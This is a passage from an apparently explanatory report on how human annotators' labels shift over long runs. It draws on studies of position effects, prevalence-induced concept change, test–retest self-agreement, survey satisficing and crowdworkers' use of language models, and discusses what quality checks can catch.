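| All 50 tweets for hate speech, then all 50 again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All 50 tweets for offensive language, then all 50 again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Layout changed the share of tweets labelled hateful by up to 6.7 points and the share labelled offensive by up to 7.4, more than position did. Layout also affected the models that Kern and colleagues trained on the labels. Those trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive tweets.

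The last two rows of the table bear directly on long runs. Both groups saw the same tweets in the same order, but one judged offensiveness on a first pass and the other on a second pass, after 50 judgments about hate speech. The share of tweets judged offensive was 4.6 percentage points lower in the second-pass group, and differences between tweets can't explain the gap. The share judged to be hate speech also dropped, from 33.5% to 31.8%, but with roughly 180 people in each group, a gap that small may be chance.

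People on the second pass had also just answered another question about each tweet, which might have changed how they saw it. Results from the two-screen layouts suggest that it didn't, at least for offensive language. Those annotators answered the two questions back to back, and it made almost no difference whether the offensiveness question came first (58.5%) or second (58.8%). Kern and colleagues raise fatigue as a possible explanation for the drop but did not test it. Another possible explanation is that an insult is less striking on a second reading.

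The slope and the two passes are fair evidence that people become slightly less ready to call a tweet offensive within their first hundred judgments, but not that they become less accurate, because the experiment has no true labels. Kern and colleagues saw no reason to treat the tweets' older labels as more correct than their own. Annotators may have been too strict at first, in which case the later labels are better. They may equally have stopped reading carefully. Beck and colleagues tentatively favor fatigue or boredom as the explanation, but getting used to bad language would produce the same slope.

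### A trial with trained professionals

Breast screening judgments can be checked against biopsies and later diagnoses. In England, two readers examine every woman's mammograms, usually working through a batch in the same order. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women. For each batch, software randomly assigned the two readers to work in the same order or in opposite orders. If readers miss more cancers towards the end of a batch, opposite orders should help, because no woman would come late for both readers. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the gain of 0.05 points (one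 extra cancer per 2,000 women) that the trial was designed to detect. Batches were short, with a median of 35 women, and only 16 centres had systems meant to hide the first reader's decision from the second.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), by members of the same team, used the trial's records to follow readers through longer stretches of work, up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. The cancer detection rate stayed flat while the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, so readers raised fewer false alarms. They also worked faster, taking 55 seconds per woman instead of 74. The recall rate fell whichever end of the list a reader started from, so differences between the women at the top and bottom of the list don't explain the drop.

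Later mammograms, like later tweets, received fewer positive judgments, and in the clinic this was an improvement. The readers were recalling many healthy women at first, and their threshold for raising an alarm probably rose as they went on. But a higher threshold can do harm, and in a similar Norwegian study, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 women while cancer detection fell by about 5%. The English readers could also choose when to rest, and crowdworkers with a quota may feel less free to stop.

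### The effect of the preceding item

Every item after the first also has a neighbour before it, and the neighbour can influence the label. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured this in four sets of crowdsourced judgments using autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. They wanted to know whether a worker's previous answer helps to predict the next one, once you already know what the next answer ought to be. For ratings on a scale, the model is

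$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Gold}_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the worker's answer to the current item, $Y_{t-1}$ is their answer to the previous item, and $\text{Gold}_t$ is a trusted answer to the current item. For yes/no questions, the researchers used the logistic version of the model, which predicts the odds of a "yes". If workers judge every item independently, $\beta_1$ is zero.

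A positive $\beta_1$ means that the previous answer shifts the next one towards it, which happens when people use their last rating as an anchor and adjust from there. A negative value means that the previous answer shifts the next one away. One possible reason is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random sequence must even out quickly. A worker who expects half the answers to be "yes" and has just given several "yes" answers in a row may feel that a "no" is due. Contrast could also produce a negative value, since an ordinary item looks better straight after a terrible one.

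The table gives the results for the better workers in each set, meaning those whose answers passed a check for quality.

| Task | Items per batch | $\beta_1$ | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the second text follow from the first? | 20 | −0.169 | An item with a 50% chance of "yes" after a "no" has a 46% chance after a "yes" |
| Which of two events came first? | 10 | −0.567 | The same chance falls from 50% to 36% |
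| How strong is each emotion in this headline? | 10 | −0.01 | No clear effect |
| How well does this translation keep the meaning? | 100 | +0.030 | A previous score one standard deviation higher raises the next by 0.03 |

The effect for the order of events is large when careless workers are excluded. Across all workers, the coefficient was 0.198 and not clearly different from zero, possibly because people who gave the same answer to a whole batch hid the effect. Headlines showed no effect, perhaps because workers rated several emotions for each headline, which put six other ratings between one anger score and the next.

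In the translation ratings, the effect also weakened over a batch among the better workers. Their $\beta_1$ was 0.044 in the first third of the batch, 0.032 in the middle and 0.015 at the end, so in this respect their later judgments were better than their early ones. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people need time to settle on how they will use a 100-point scale. Workers whose ratings failed the quality check had a coefficient of about 0.2 throughout.

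Effects of this size matter mainly because voting and averaging may not remove them. Mathur and colleagues compared translations that followed a good one with translations that followed a bad one. Those after a good translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher with one worker's scores, and still 0.12 higher with the average of fifteen workers' scores. All the workers had seen the translations in the same order, so the preceding translation biased their scores in the same direction and their errors were correlated. Part of the gap may come from an uneven list, as with the tweets, since the translations after good ones may have been slightly better.

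The remedy is to shuffle the items separately for each worker. A translation then follows a good translation for some workers and a bad one for others, so the errors tend to cancel in the average. Separate shuffles also spread any position effect evenly across items, but they don't remove it. If all workers become more lenient over a batch, they will still label a smaller share of items offensive than they would in shorter batches.

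### When the mix of items changes

Shuffling keeps the mix of items roughly steady throughout a batch. In ongoing work the mix can change, for instance if a company bans its most abusive customers and Mara sees fewer insults every month. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested how such a change affects people's standards.

In the first of the seven experiments, students watched 1,000 dots appear one at a time, each for half a second, in shades running from purple to blue. They pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the share of blue dots was 50% for the first 200, then fell in steps to 6% by the 351st and stayed there. As blue dots became rare, the second group's idea of blue widened to include some purples, so over the last 200 dots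 they called dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start.

The other experiments tested how far this extends:

- **Warning.** Students who knew in advance that blue dots would become less common shifted anyway.
- **Instructions and money.** Some students heard that they should answer the same way if they saw a dot again, and some of these could also win $10 for being among the five most consistent. Both groups shifted. The coefficient that measures the shift was about 30% smaller with the prize than with neither instructions nor prize, but the instructions alone didn't reduce it.
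- **Speed of the change.** A sudden drop from 50% to 6% had the same effect as a gradual one.
- **Direction.** When blue dots became more common, rising from 6% to 50%, students became less willing to call a dot blue.
- **Faces.** As threatening faces became rarer over 800 trials, students began to see milder faces as threats.
- **Ethics.** Students approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments on people. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it really causes itching.

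Like the students in several of these experiments, paid annotators have written instructions, some reason to be consistent, and often a warning about what to expect. None of these prevented the shift in the experiments. People's standard changes, and Levari and colleagues point out that questions such as "Is this dot blue?" have no objectively correct answer by which to score people. They present the shift as curves and model coefficients, with no single figure for its size. The groups were also small, with 342 participants analyzed across all seven experiments, all of them Harvard students.

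The students who saw a steady mix of dots judged each shade almost the same way in the first and last parts of the session. If they had become erratic, they would have called more purple dots blue and more blue dots "not blue", and the late curve would have been flatter than the early one. Up to 1,000 quick judgments in one session therefore made no visible difference to their standard or their consistency. But judging a dot takes much less effort than reading a tweet, and the students could rest after every 50 dots.

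### Feedback reverses the shift

Older research on searching for rare things had found the opposite. People who check simulated X-rays of luggage miss more weapons when weapons are rare, because they become less willing to report an unclear one. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the difference depended on whether people were told if their answers were right. They preregistered the study, recruited 60 workers on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 51. Each worker judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and in both sets the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200.

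Without feedback, the category of blue widened, as in the original experiments. With feedback, it narrowed, and people called fewer dots blue across the whole range of colours, leaving out even some that were unmistakably blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case.

Lyu and colleagues explain the reversal by what people can notice about their own work. Without feedback, people notice that they are pressing "blue" less often, take this for a mistake, and compensate by calling doubtful dots blue. With feedback, they see their errors, most of which are false alarms when blue is rare. Suppose someone misjudges one dot in ten, whatever its colour. If 50 dots in 100 are blue, they miss five blue dots and wrongly call five purple ones blue. If only ten are blue, they miss one and wrongly call nine purple ones blue. Because they see far more false alarms than misses,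 they become more cautious about saying "blue".

A second experiment, with 48 workers and shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, only partly agreed with the first. Feedback again narrowed the category. Without feedback, the category widened for people who did that half of the experiment first, but didn't shift for people who had just finished the half with feedback. Lyu's team also mention a study by other researchers in which fingerprint examiners who received no feedback didn't shift in either direction. The widening is therefore repeatable, but it depends on the material and on what people have just been doing. The replication isn't fully independent, since Levari worked on both papers.

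Annotators usually get no feedback on most of their items, so widening is the more likely risk when a category becomes rare. Gold questions could counter it if workers learn immediately whether they answered correctly. Lyu and colleagues similarly suggest mixing a few cases with known answers into doctors' ordinary ones. However, they had tested only feedback given after every answer, and the effect of occasional feedback was still unknown.

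## Giving the same person the same item twice

In the dot experiments, researchers could see "blue" widen because similar shades kept coming up throughout the session. Most labelling projects show each item to a person only once, so nobody can tell whether that person would label it the same way a month later. To find out, researchers can use a test–retest design, in which they either hide repeats among new items or send people back to the same items after weeks or months, and then measure self-agreement.

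Giving the same person the same item twice keeps the difficulty constant, which removes the main doubt about the Setswana records, where the later tweets may have been more difficult. The method's weakness is that people who recognise an item may repeat their earlier answer without judging it again, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A longer gap makes this less likely, but it also gives their standards more time to change. A self-agreement figure therefore means little unless you know how long the gap was.

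### Telling inconsistency from drift

Suppose Mara's supervisor slips the first 100 messages back in at the end of her run, and Mara changes her mind about ten of the 20 blunt ones. Her self-agreement is 90%. If her standard has shifted so that she now considers bluntness civil, all ten changes go from rude to civil. If she is just inconsistent about blunt messages, about five go from rude to civil and five go the other way.

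McNemar's test compares these two counts and ignores the items that kept their label. Say Mara has a 30% chance of calling a particular message rude each time she sees it. She is as likely to answer "rude" and then "civil" (0.3 × 0.7) as "civil" and then "rude" (0.7 × 0.3). As long as nothing about her has changed, the two kinds of change should be equally common, even if one label is much rarer than the other.

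Let *b* be the number of items that change to "rude" and *c* the number that change from "rude" to something else. The exact version of the test asks how often *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly:

$$p = 2 \times \sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

With ten changes in one direction and none in the other, *p* is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002, so chance is a poor explanation. With five in each direction, *p* is 1, the value used whenever the formula gives more than 1.

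The supervisor has to pick the repeats without looking at Mara's first answers. If the supervisor repeats only messages that Mara called rude, any changed answer will go from rude to civil, whether or not her standard has drifted.

### Eighty hidden repeats

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, ran this test on two members of their team. They were studying the phrase "rather than", which was about seven times as frequent in a sample of language-technology papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. The annotators, A1 and A2, read 1,000 uses of the phrase without knowing which paper each came from. They marked each use as annoying, legitimate or unsure, with a fourth label for garbled text.

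The team worried that reading hundreds of examples would itself make the phrase annoying. The annotators worked in two batches on different days, and in each batch 40 items from early in a person's order came back later under new identifiers. A1 gave 61 of the 80 repeats the same label as before, and A2 gave 67. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The changes that involved "annoying" were few:

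| | Changed to "annoying" | Changed from "annoying" | Exact McNemar *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| A2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

A1's seven changes split four to three. A2's two changes both go the same way, but two changes can never give a *p* below 0.5. Even if all the changes go in one direction, it takes at least six to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. A1 called only 9% of all uses annoying and A2 only 7%, so 80 repeats would contain about seven such uses for A1 and five for A2. With so few, the test could have detected only a large drift.

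The repeats also couldn't show whether A2's standard changed between batches, because every repeat came in the same batch as its original. A2 found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no rise within either batch. Showing A2 some of the first day's sentences again on the second day could have revealed whether A2 had become less tolerant or the new sentences were worse. The rise may also be due to chance, since the trend over A2's whole labelling order was just short of significant (*p* = 0.07).

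A1, by contrast, felt the phrase growing more annoying with exposure, but A1's labels show no lasting rise after the start. Across successive fifths of the work, A1 called 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8% of the uses annoying. In a later session with new sentences, A1's rate for 2026 papers was higher than before (17.9% against 11.5%) and A2's was lower (5.0% against 8.3%). If long exposure changes this kind of judgment, it doesn't change everyone's in the same direction.

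The repeats also helped explain the annotators' disagreement, which could otherwise have been mistaken for carelessness. A1 found 91 uses annoying and A2 found 66, but only 19 annoyed both. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that each annotator was far more consistent with their own "annoying" judgments than with the other's, so most of the disagreement reflects different tastes.

### Stability and interpretation

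Identifying a noun, unlike deciding whether a phrase is annoying, is usually not a matter of taste. *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) found almost perfect self-agreement on grammar. Working alone, Pizzorno corrected the grammatical analysis of about 1,800 sentences from inventories that notaries in Marseille compiled between 1258 and 1446. Pizzorno did not deliberately repeat any sentences, but the notaries wrote in formulas, so 64 sequences of words recurred in rounds weeks or months apart.

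That gave 286 pairs of decisions to compare. The part of speech matched in 99.3% of them, and the word's grammatical link to the rest of the sentence matched in 99.65%. Only two sequences received different analyses. In one of them, Pizzorno treated the word *lapidis* ("of stone") once as an adjective and once as a noun.

Pizzorno calls these figures an upper bound, because it is easiest to be consistent on exact repeats. The working method probably raised them further, because Pizzorno was correcting the suggestions of a model that, from the second round on, had been trained on Pizzorno's own earlier corrections. If the model suggested the same analysis as last time, leaving it unchanged counted as self-agreement.

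*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports far lower figures. One expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions in the story, such as preparation, exchange or disruption. The reader did this three times for each myth, with five weeks to ten months between readings. The table gives Cohen's kappa between these readings.

| Myth | Where segments begin | Which function they have |
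|---|---|---|
| *Inanna and Enki* | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| *Inanna's Descent* | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gudea Cylinders | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The reader divided the texts in much the same places each time but labeled the pieces differently. This person had devised the seven functions, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes. In two of the myths, the same function began one step earlier or later than in another reading about twice as often as chance would produce. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, so it needs confirming with other readers.

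The amount of interpretation each task needed may not explain the difference in stability, because the two projects also gave their labelers different guidance. Pizzorno had detailed written guidelines and a model's suggestions, while Shvets's reader worked from seven label names with no definitions. A rule for where "negotiation" ends and "exchange" begins might have made the labels considerably more stable.

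Comparisons within one study are safer, because the person and the gap stay the same. The table above is one example, and *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) provides another. In that study, 25 people looked for persuasion techniques in the same 30 dialogues at the start and end of a month's work. When people had marked flattery the first time, they marked it again in 74.5% of cases. For "liking", which the researchers class as abstract and emotional, the figure was only 40.8%. Part of that difference could come from how common each label is, since people repeat a common label more often by chance. Still, stability probably falls as a task calls for more interpretation. Both comparisons fit this pattern, as do the words on which Pizzorno wavered, though none of these studies varied the amount of interpretation on purpose.

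### When the second answer is better

Low self-agreement can result from learning as well as from erratic labeling. Suppose Mara studies the guidelines and labels all 20 blunt messages correctly on the second showing, correcting five she had wrongly called rude and five she had wrongly called civil. Her self-agreement is 90% and McNemar's test gives a *p* of 1, the same results she would get by being erratic. A third showing could separate the two cases, because Mara would repeat her second answers if she had learned.

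Markiewicz and colleagues studied whether people learn anything from long annotation work. They used 1,021 AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. The annotators were five psychologists and five communication experts, whom the researchers count as experts, along with five teachers, five parents and five adolescents. For each dialogue, annotators chose from 20 influence techniques, stated how certain they were, and described in their own words the influencer's intentions, the target's reactions and the possible consequences.

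After a training session, each person labelled 30 dialogues in a week, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. At roughly six minutes a dialogue, that is about 23 hours of work.

| | First time | Second time | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per dialogue | 6.56 | 5.86 | yes (*p* = 0.0009) |
| Stated certainty, on a five-level scale | 3.67 | 3.92 | yes (*p* < 0.001) |
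| Consequences listed per dialogue, experts | 2.28 | 3.27 | yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| Consequences listed per dialogue, others | 2.45 | 2.51 | no |
| Agreement between annotators on techniques | 0.319 | 0.327 | no |
| Workload score | 50.8 | 60.6 | yes |

The agreement figures use a version of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit when two people's lists of techniques overlap. Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among experts and fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the others. Self-agreement was higher, averaging 0.442 (0.514 for experts and 0.394 for the others), but people still changed many of their labels.

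People repeated only about 65% of their labels for a typical technique, although the total number of techniques they marked hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816. Uses of "liking" fell by a quarter, while uses of "labeling" (one of the 20 techniques) rose by 46%, and the most frequent swap was from "liking" to "labeling". A supervisor who tracked only the total would have missed these changes. Markiewicz and colleagues take the swap as a sign that annotators had moved from broad impressions to more specific categories. That may be right, but without an answer key, it could also be a drift towards a favourite label.

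The written answers are better evidence, because someone who had stopped trying would be unlikely to write more. Experts listed more intentions, reactions and consequences the second time, while the others listed about as many as before. Across all groups, descriptions of consequences became more detailed in 55% of the comparisons and less detailed in 32%. An AI model coded these changes with the order of the answers hidden, and the researchers checked its coding. The gains were strongest among the five communication experts, so these few people may account for much of the result.

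The 174 dialogues in between may not have produced the gains. People may think of another consequence just because they are reading a text for the second time. The researchers also held a session after the first round to answer questions, which could have changed how people worked. A control group that labelled the 30 dialogues twice, with the session but without the long stretch of work, would have shown how much the practice added. The evidence that practice helped is stronger for speed, because people also got steadily faster on the new dialogues in the middle.

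The researchers also tested label quality by using each set of labels to teach language models to detect the techniques. They scored the models against majority labels from the dialogues annotated between the two rounds. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a model with 30 worked examples in its instructions scored 0.521 using first-round labels and 0.536 using last-round labels. With three examples, the gap shrank to 0.001. It was also negligible when a label required only two of the five annotators to agree, instead of three.

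This test doesn't show whether the later labels were more accurate, because the same 25 people supplied the labels used as the standard. If their habits changed early, perhaps after the question session, and then stayed the same, the last round would match the middle labels better than the first round did, even if the change had made their labels less accurate.

The annotators thought they had improved, rating their own competence a little over half a standard deviation higher than before. But they also found the second round more demanding and more frustrating, and the workload questionnaire showed that they were less satisfied with their performance. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as a stage of learning in which people become aware of their mistakes. Four weeks of taxing work could also have worn them out. One of the five annotators interviewed afterwards said that later texts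 felt more ambiguous and took longer.

The study therefore makes it plausible that annotators improve, especially if they already know the subject, but it doesn't show that they do. It is also evidence against a simple decline in which people speed up by putting in less effort, because these annotators worked faster and the experts among them wrote more.

### Consistent mistakes

The four studies followed only 29 people in total, and three relied on one or two annotators with a close interest in the results. None studied crowdworkers. Somebody paid a few cents per answer may not have the same motive to judge each item properly as an annotator who devised the categories or wrote the paper.

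*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) presents software that scores annotators on how well they agree with other people, and with themselves on items they have labelled twice. A project can then give more weight to labels from high scorers. In an earlier project that used the method, weighting raised a classifier's F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, from 0.691 to 0.740. Weighting by self-agreement alone also helped, so consistency seems to be related to quality, although rewarding self-agreement can also reward the wrong thing.

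A person with a fixed misunderstanding of the guidelines would still get a perfect score for self-agreement. At the start of her run, Mara would have repeated every label a minute later, even though 10% of them were wrong. Her supervisor could detect this by showing her some gold questions twice, which would reveal whether her answers had changed and whether the new ones were any better.

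## Shortcuts that save workers effort

Mara could score perfectly on self-agreement without reading the messages, by labelling them all civil. Each repeated message would get the same label as before, but half of her labels would be wrong.

People who fill in long questionnaires face the same temptation to take shortcuts, and survey researchers have studied it for decades. They have also randomised question order across respondents, which labelling projects rarely do.

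### Why people settle for a passable answer

*Data Quality in Telephone Surveys and the Effect of Questionnaire Length* (Roberts, Eva and colleagues, 2010) uses a model in which answering a survey question takes four steps: understanding the question, searching memory, forming a judgment and matching it to one of the available answers. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed that people satisfice when these steps take more effort than they are willing to make. Weak satisficing means going through all four steps superficially, while strong satisficing means skipping some altogether, for example by answering "don't know" every time. Labelling involves much the same steps, except that workers mostly look at the item on the screen instead of searching their memory.

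*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* explains that, in Krosnick's theory, satisficing is less likely among people who are good at this kind of thinking or motivated to think carefully, and more likely when the question is difficult.

Under the theory, shortcuts could become more or less common over a long labelling run. Motivation tends to fade and tired people find it harder to concentrate, which should make shortcuts more common, but practice makes the task easier, which should make them less common. The Visual Genome workers who verified answers 25% faster without losing accuracy may have benefited from practice more than they suffered from boredom.

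Five shortcuts matter most in labelling, and most have a close counterpart in surveys.

| Shortcut in a labelling job | Counterpart in a survey | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Giving one label to item after item | Rating every statement at the same point on a scale | Long runs of identical labels |
| Picking the first acceptable option | Choosing an option near the top of a printed list | Too many labels from the top of the menu |
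| Answering "no" because "yes" leads to more questions | The same | Fewer "yes" answers once workers know the form |
| Reusing stock phrases | Giving very short answers to open questions | Repetitive text |
| Rushing | The same | Short times per item |

The long-running projects showed possible signs of two of these shortcuts. In Visual Genome, 7% of describers used stock phrases, and in Setswana, runs of identical labels grew longer.

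### Experiments that move a question

The best-known experiment on survey length is by Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*. They told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and randomized the order of its question blocks. People answered later questions faster, wrote shorter answers to open ones, and gave more uniform ratings when several items shared a scale. Fewer people started or finished the survey when the stated time was longer.

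Roberts and colleagues randomly assigned people in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland to telephone interviews of about 30, 45 or 60 minutes, and placed the same questions on happiness and wellbeing at a different point in each. Answers were of lower quality when the questions came later. In the earlier research they review, one shortcut, giving more uniform ratings, was often more common late in a questionnaire, but a 1971 study found no late increase in another, agreeing with whatever the question asserted.

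Much larger losses appeared in surveys that asked people to remember things. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?* (Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022), interviewers questioned more than 5,000 people in rural Liberia and Malawi about their household's property, spending and health, in interviews that took about two and a half hours. The researchers put three groups of questions into one of six orders at random. Comparing answers by elapsed time alone would have been misleading, because a household with several crops takes longer to interview and may also have more property to report. Questions about assets began after 77 minutes on average in one order and after 106 in another.

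Scaled up to a full extra hour of interviewing, the losses were:

- 26–64% fewer items when people could list as many as they liked, such as gifts of money to relatives
- a 10–19% higher chance of reporting nothing for an item that the interviewer read from a list
- 25% less reported spending on food

These figures extrapolate beyond the experiment, which never delayed a question by more than about half an hour on average. If the decline is steady, a half-hour delay would reduce reported food spending by roughly an eighth. Interviewers also get tired and may stop prompting people for more, and the random order can't separate their fatigue from the respondents'.

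Two other experiments had similar results. In rural Ghana, *Are we done yet?* randomised the order in which respondents described each household member's work. Moving a person down one place reduced the number of activities reported for them by 2.2%. *I Am So Tired! I Don't Know What to Do!*, a Bank of Canada paper, found that people scored 5–15% lower on financial literacy when those questions came at the end of a survey. This result is especially useful because financial literacy questions usually have right answers, while most of these experiments measure only effort.

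Longer surveys don't always produce worse answers. *The effects of questionnaire length on response rate* (Sandelin, 2022) describes an experiment in which 4,000 Gothenburg residents received 149 questions and another 4,000 received 205. The longer version lowered the response rate from 48.5% to 45.8%. Among people who responded, it made no significant difference to how many questions they skipped or how many gave up partway. Household income, asked about near the end, correlated equally strongly in both versions with earlier answers such as how often people ate out.

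Sandelin's null result conflicts less with Galesic and Bosnjak's findings than it seems to. Sandelin didn't measure speed, the length of written answers or the uniformity of ratings, all of which changed in the web survey. Both studies measured skipped questions, but Roberts and colleagues report that Galesic and Bosnjak found only weak effects on them. The longer questionnaire might also have put off the people most likely to answer carelessly, just as struggling crowdworkers may leave a job before their accuracy falls.

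The study closest to labelling is *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*. In a conjoint experiment, people repeatedly choose between options described by a list of features, such as two candidates with different ages, jobs and policies. Workers on Mechanical Turk and members of another online panel did up to 30 of these tasks. Satisficing increased by a detectable but quite limited amount. The tasks are much like comparing two answers from a language model, but paid raters make far more than 30 comparisons and read more for each one.

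The experiments suggest that answer quality falls most when people have to recall something or write it down, and least when they choose between options in front of them. None of the studies deliberately varied the type of response, and Jeong and colleagues warn that their listed items may differ from their open questions in other ways. If the pattern is real, long runs are less of a concern for simple labelling than for jobs that require written explanations.

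### Learning which answers lead to more work

A filter question, such as "Did you buy a coat last month?", leads to follow-up questions about the price and the shop only if the answer is yes. Researchers can ask the follow-ups immediately after each filter (the interleafed format) or ask all the filters first (the grouped format). Earlier experiments on mental health found that people said yes to later filters less often in the interleafed format. *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* points out that people might have wanted to avoid a sensitive subject or to shorten the interview.

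Even with ordinary subjects, a lower number of yeses doesn't show which format is more accurate. People in the interleafed format may learn to say no falsely, but people in the grouped format may fall into a rhythm of saying yes. *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) could distinguish these explanations because it linked telephone answers to high-quality administrative records. The records strongly supported the first explanation, that people learned a yes led to more questions and began to say no to avoid them. They gave less support to the idea that people agreed too readily, and the grouped format produced more accurate answers. But the false noes didn't always appear.

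Jeong and colleagues doubt that this kind of learning explains most of the losses they found. They also randomised the order of some sections in telephone surveys of 30 to 40 minutes. The respondents had already answered several rounds, so they should have known which answers led to more questions. Moving a section later had about the same effect as in the long interviews. The researchers argue that people exploiting what they had learned would have said no from the start of each call, so a section's position would have made no difference. The result therefore suggests that mental effort was wearing people down.

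The argument isn't decisive, because someone can know about a shortcut and use it only when they get impatient. Jeong and colleagues also found that late in the interview people left out livestock and durable goods, which are hard to forget. The researchers accept that some people were probably taking the shortcut.

Labelling forms often have filters too. Suppose "rude" opens a second screen on which Mara must highlight the offending words and rate their severity, while "civil" takes her straight to the next message. She can save time by labelling blunt messages "civil". Her supervisor would see the share of rude messages fall and might conclude that she had got used to bluntness, when in fact she had become less willing to do the extra work.

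A single extra click might influence an answer. In the tweet experiment on question layout, people who answered both questions on one screen gave the fewest "hateful" and "offensive" labels. On that screen, "neither" took one click and choosing both labels took two. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it requires the least clicking. But an earlier experiment they cite doesn't fit an explanation based on clicks, because people labelled 40.0% of tweets offensive on a single screen and only 34–35% when the questions were on separate screens.

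### Workers who hand the task to a language model

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, workers have been able to save effort by asking a language model to do the task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave the first well-known estimate of how many do this. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers and estimated that 33–46% used a language model.

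The study combined a classifier, a model trained to distinguish summaries written by people from those written by ChatGPT, with keystroke records, which show whether a worker typed or pasted the text. Neither method is enough alone. An honest worker may write a draft in another program and paste it, and a dishonest one can retype a model's answer by hand. The study was also small and covered a task that language models do particularly well, so its estimated range is weak evidence about crowd work in general.

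*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), a larger follow-up by the same team and others, estimated that around 30% of workers used a language model for a summarising task when nobody had told them whether they could. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on a popular platform for research participants, and 34% reported having used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share who used a model on one task and the second is the share who admit to ever having done so. Both predate the latest models, which are more capable and harder to recognise.

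Classifiers miss some AI-written answers and wrongly flag some human ones, and how much these errors matter depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written answers and 5% of human ones. If 30% of 1,000 answers are AI-written, it flags 270 of those and 35 human answers, so about one in nine flagged answers is human. If only 2% are AI-written, it flags 18 of those and 49 human answers, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers are human.

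The same detector is better at estimating how common cheating is. When researchers know both error rates, they can work back from the flagged share *F* to the true share *p*:

$$p = \frac{F - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05}$$

With 305 flags in 1,000 answers, *p* is 0.30, which is the true share. But the correction depends on knowing how well the detector works on the models people currently use. If a new model reduces the detection rate from 90% to 50% and the researchers don't notice, they will see 185 flags and estimate that 16% of answers are AI-written when the true figure is still 30%.

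Both methods work only on written answers. A worker who pastes a tweet into a chatbot, reads "negative" and clicks "negative" leaves no prose to classify and no pasted answer to record. The estimates above therefore come from writing tasks and can't be applied directly to the multiple-choice labelling behind much of this report's evidence.

A label from a language model may well be more accurate than one from a bored person. The follow-up study found that summaries written with a model were of high quality but resembled one another more than human summaries did. That similarity is a problem for majority voting. If each of three annotators independently has a 30% chance of copying the same model's answer, at least two of them will do so on 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6% of items. On those items, the majority vote is the model's answer.

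### What the usual checks catch

Gold questions reliably catch people who click at random, but they are much worse at catching people who are careless only on hard items. In a job where 80% of items are clear and 20% are hard, a careful worker and a careless one might both get every clear item right. On the hard items, the careful worker might be right 90% of the time, while the careless one guesses and is right half the time. Overall, the careful worker would be 98% accurate and the careless one 90%. The table shows how often each would pass a test of 20 gold questions.

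| Where the gold questions come from | Pass mark | Careful worker passes | Careless worker passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear items only | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| All items, chosen at random | 18 | 99% | 68% |
| Hard items only | 15 | 99% | 2% |

Requesters have a good reason to use clear items as gold questions, because a worker who fails them may not get paid. People often disagree about the right answer to a hard item, so requesters who used hard items would sometimes punish careful workers for a reasonable judgment. Gold questions therefore tend to come from the items where careless work does the least harm.

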